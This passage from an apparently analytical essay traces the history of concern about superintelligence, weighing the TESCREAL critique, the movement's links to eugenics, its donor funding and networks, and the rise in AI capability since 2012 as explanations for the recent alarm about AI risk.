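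Beard and Torres argue that transhumanists gradually came to see the dangers of new technologies through their interest in the benefits. The same technologies might create an immensely long and happy future or prevent it, so people who expected such a future thought they had more to lose. *From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat* describes a similar range of transhumanist visions, from utopias to warnings of catastrophe. Yudkowsky's change of mind about superintelligence fits Beard and Torres's explanation well.

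Timnit Gebru and Torres made a much broader accusation in a 2024 paper. They argued that a group of related movements, which they call TESCREAL, drives the race to build human-level AI and descends from early twentieth-century eugenics. According to Wikipedia's *Émile P. Torres*, the letters stand for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Longtermism is the view that improving the distant future should be a moral priority, because most of the people who will ever live may live then.

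There is evidence for the link with eugenics. Harper quotes the biologist Julian Huxley, who later popularised the word "transhumanism", warning in 1936 that humanity would "gradually destroy itself" unless it adopted eugenics. Good's 1962 chapter shows a little of the same thinking in its fallback plan of breeding geniuses, but his argument about machines that design machines does not depend on it. Harper criticises Bostrom's circle but calls Torres's claim that Bostrom's philosophy could lead to genocide "rather hyperbolic".

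Gebru and Torres made the accusation publicly before publishing their paper. In 2023 James Hughes, a former head of the World Transhumanist Association, and Eli Sennesh responded to those earlier versions by calling the TESCREAL account a conspiracy theory. They objected that it lumps together movements with incompatible beliefs. There is some support for this in *"Staring into the Singularity" and Other Posthuman Tales*, where Taillandier (2021) finds three partly conflicting ideas of how the future should come about. One relies on individuals who are free to remake themselves, another on the market, and the third on rational calculation of everyone's long-term interests. Most extropians wanted private companies to replace the state altogether, whereas Bostrom wanted governments to cooperate more closely and even favoured overriding national sovereignty to prevent human extinction.

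People with different politics can still share forums and donors. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, describes a community that grew through online forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. Its members then took jobs in companies, universities and government, where they influenced debates about AI. The paper convincingly explains how a minority view spread, but it does not show that the view is wrong, since other fields also recruit through journals, jobs and prizes. But people who depend on one another for work and approval may not hear enough criticism.

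Money made that danger worse. Harper reports that Open Philanthropy, funded by a co-founder of Facebook, pledged more than $15 million to the Future of Humanity Institute. Beard and Torres suspect that some researchers kept quiet about their objections for fear of losing donors.

Effective altruists compare causes by their importance, how neglected they are, and how much difference extra work would make, which helps explain why they gave so much attention to AI. Someone could choose AI over nuclear war because fewer people were working on it, without thinking that AI was the more likely catastrophe. The amount donors spend on AI risk is therefore a poor measure of how likely they think an AI catastrophe is.

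None of this money or organisation existed when Good wrote. Current Affairs' *The Singularity Prophets* (2020) credits Bostrom with making the intelligence explosion respectable as a threat, which is a claim about how the idea spread. Bostrom's circle brought the argument readers, created careers for people working on it and developed a detailed theory, but took its central step from earlier work. Beard and Torres accept that the first existential risk scholars' claims are not necessarily false just because their values were narrow.

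O'Sullivan also points to the interests of AI companies, arguing that warnings of superintelligence make executives look indispensable, attract investment and distract governments from present harms. But if financial interest explained the belief, other people with money in AI should share it, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who has a great deal of money in AI, ridicules the fear of extinction. Financial interest may explain why some executives repeat the warning in public, but we cannot tell from it whether they believe it.

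### Money or better machines?

The explanations for the idea's origin are compatible. Good could have taken the loop from science fiction, found a reason to believe it in the perceptron, and borrowed the word "explosion" from the nuclear age. Religion could have made the same idea more appealing to his readers. The explanations compete more directly in explaining the years since 2012, when donors spent much more on AI risk and AI became much more capable.

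Publication counts do not show which explanation is right. Beard and Torres repeat Bostrom's finding that, over three decades, scholars published far more papers about dung beetles than about human extinction. This shows that few people studied extinction under that name, but one total for the whole period cannot show when interest rose. A search for "human extinction" would also miss many papers on nuclear winter, and a search for "singularity" would find many about black holes.

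The events of November 2022 provide a rough test of whether donors were sustaining the alarm. The cryptocurrency company FTX collapsed that month. Its founder had been one of the largest donors to longtermist causes, and its charitable fund had promised more than $100 million in grants that year. OpenAI released ChatGPT later that month. If donors had been sustaining the alarm, it should have weakened after they lost so much money, but it grew much stronger. Geoffrey Hinton, who had spent decades developing neural networks, said in 2023 that he no longer thought machines more intelligent than people were 30 to 50 years away. The warnings also continued after Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute in 2024.

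The test suggests that better machines were the main cause of the recent alarm, but it is imperfect because other large donors kept funding the cause. Groups they supported wrote the open letter and the one-sentence statement that made news in 2023. ChatGPT brought those groups an audience, and signing these documents let worried scientists state their concern publicly.

Money and machines are also not fully separate causes, because people who believed in the singularity helped pay for the companies whose progress later persuaded others to take it seriously. In 2010 the founders of DeepMind approached the investor Peter Thiel through the Singularity Institute's annual conference, and he became one of their first backers. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, which added to the fear that led Musk to help found OpenAI.
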